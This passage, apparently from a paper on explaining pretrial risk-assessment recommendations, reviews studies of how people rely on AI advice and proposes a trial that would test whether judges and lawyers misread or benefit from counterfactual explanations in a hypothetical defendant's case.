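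In their own experiment, 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

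Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the conclusions agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often and improved their accuracy. But when an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate just by following it more often, even if they are no better at catching its mistakes.

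A report that displays McGrath's two scores side by side could have a similar effect. His recent missed hearings add points to both scores, so they partly reflect the same information. Because both are fairly high, a judge may still read them as two separate warnings. The table of points would at least show that the missed hearings count toward both.

Explanations may also discourage questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an earlier study of AI chatbots in which explanations increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. That would be a loss in court, where McGrath's list may be most useful for prompting someone to ask why he missed his hearings. The finding about sources is also a reason to prefer dates and court records, which a judge or lawyer can check, to an account of how the tool works.

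Some evidence is more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. Mishra and colleagues mention that people rely less on bad advice when an interface makes them think before accepting it, though this takes more effort. And most of these experiments tested lay people on tasks with a known right answer. Judges who already distrust the PSA may be unlikely to trust it too much.

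Even so, the study's list has a known risk and no demonstrated benefit for judges, so a court would do better to leave it off the judge's report until someone tests a better version. The report can still include the points and dates, which judges are much less likely to misread in the same way.

### Defense lawyers as readers

The list may be more useful to McGrath's lawyer than to the judge. The lawyer can ask McGrath why he missed the hearings and whether he really went to jail, and has a reason to check the entries that matter most. The list shows which entries those are, which helps a lawyer who has only ten minutes before a hearing.

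The lawyer could then turn the hypothetical into an argument: "One of his two missed hearings was during the snowstorm. If you excuse it, the tool would recommend B." The judge would know who was proposing the change and why, and the prosecutor could object. P4 imagined using explanations in a similar setting, with lawyers there to supply the background. A judge who thinks only real facts matter could accept this argument because the storm happened.

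Giving the list to defense lawyers does not help defendants whose first release decision is made on paper, without a lawyer. Overworked public defenders may not have ten minutes for it. Lawyers might also misread the list as judges did, but nobody has tested this. Some defendants might use the list themselves, since the loan experiments suggest that lay people can learn from well-presented counterfactuals, but the participants in those experiments were not in jail with their liberty at stake.

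Prosecutors should get the same list so that they can check what the defense claims about the tool. They would gain less from it, because learning that a pending charge would raise McGrath's recommendation to F helps only if they can find such a charge. The defense would gain nothing from showing the judge the list for a defendant with an A.

### A trial with judges and lay people

A trial could test misreading and usefulness separately. Researchers would randomly assign judges to see the study's original wording, the rewritten wording or no explanation. Lay people would decide the same cases, so the researchers could see whether judges differ from them. The researchers could also test query tools, ranges and tables of points on lay people before asking judges for their time.

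Each participant would decide every case from the facts alone, again after seeing the recommendation, and a third time after seeing the explanation. The group without explanations would also decide a third time, to show how often people change their minds just because they are asked again. Before and after giving the AI's advice, He and colleagues asked participants how confident they were and which three facts had mattered most. The same questions would help here, since an explanation might affect a judge's confidence or attention without changing the decision.

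The first decision matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't tell whether someone relied on advice they already agreed with. Judges in Dane County usually matched the PSA's recommendation even without seeing it, so the trial would need many cases in which judges tend to disagree with the tool. It should also compare decisions made by the same judge, because Manchanda and colleagues found that different judges can treat similar defendants very differently.

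The researchers would measure misreading by asking participants, after the last case, about the defendant's actual record, and would not correct them before then. If 80% of judges misread the original wording and 60% misread the new one, the trial would need about 82 judges per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new wording cut the rate to 40%, about 23 per group would be enough. Wistrich and colleagues recruited more judges than that, so the larger number is realistic.

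Usefulness is harder to measure because release decisions rarely have a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The researchers could make "incorrect" precise by planting mistakes in the reports. In one case, McGrath has exactly two recent missed hearings, and a document in the file shows he was in jail on the day of one. That hearing should not count, so the D is wrong and the tool should have recommended B. In a matching case, the document concerns his older missed hearing, and the D is still right.

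The files should also contain details that vary from case to case and may have little to do with risk, such as a victim's letter or a lawyer's plea. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticize laboratory studies for giving people only tidy information that is relevant to risk.

A judge who uses the explanation well would move toward B in the first case and would not treat the D as a mistake in the second. If the explanation made judges more lenient in both cases, it would not have helped them tell the cases apart. Even if the new wording ended the misreading, courts would have no reason to add the explanations to their reports unless judges handled the two cases better with them than without them.
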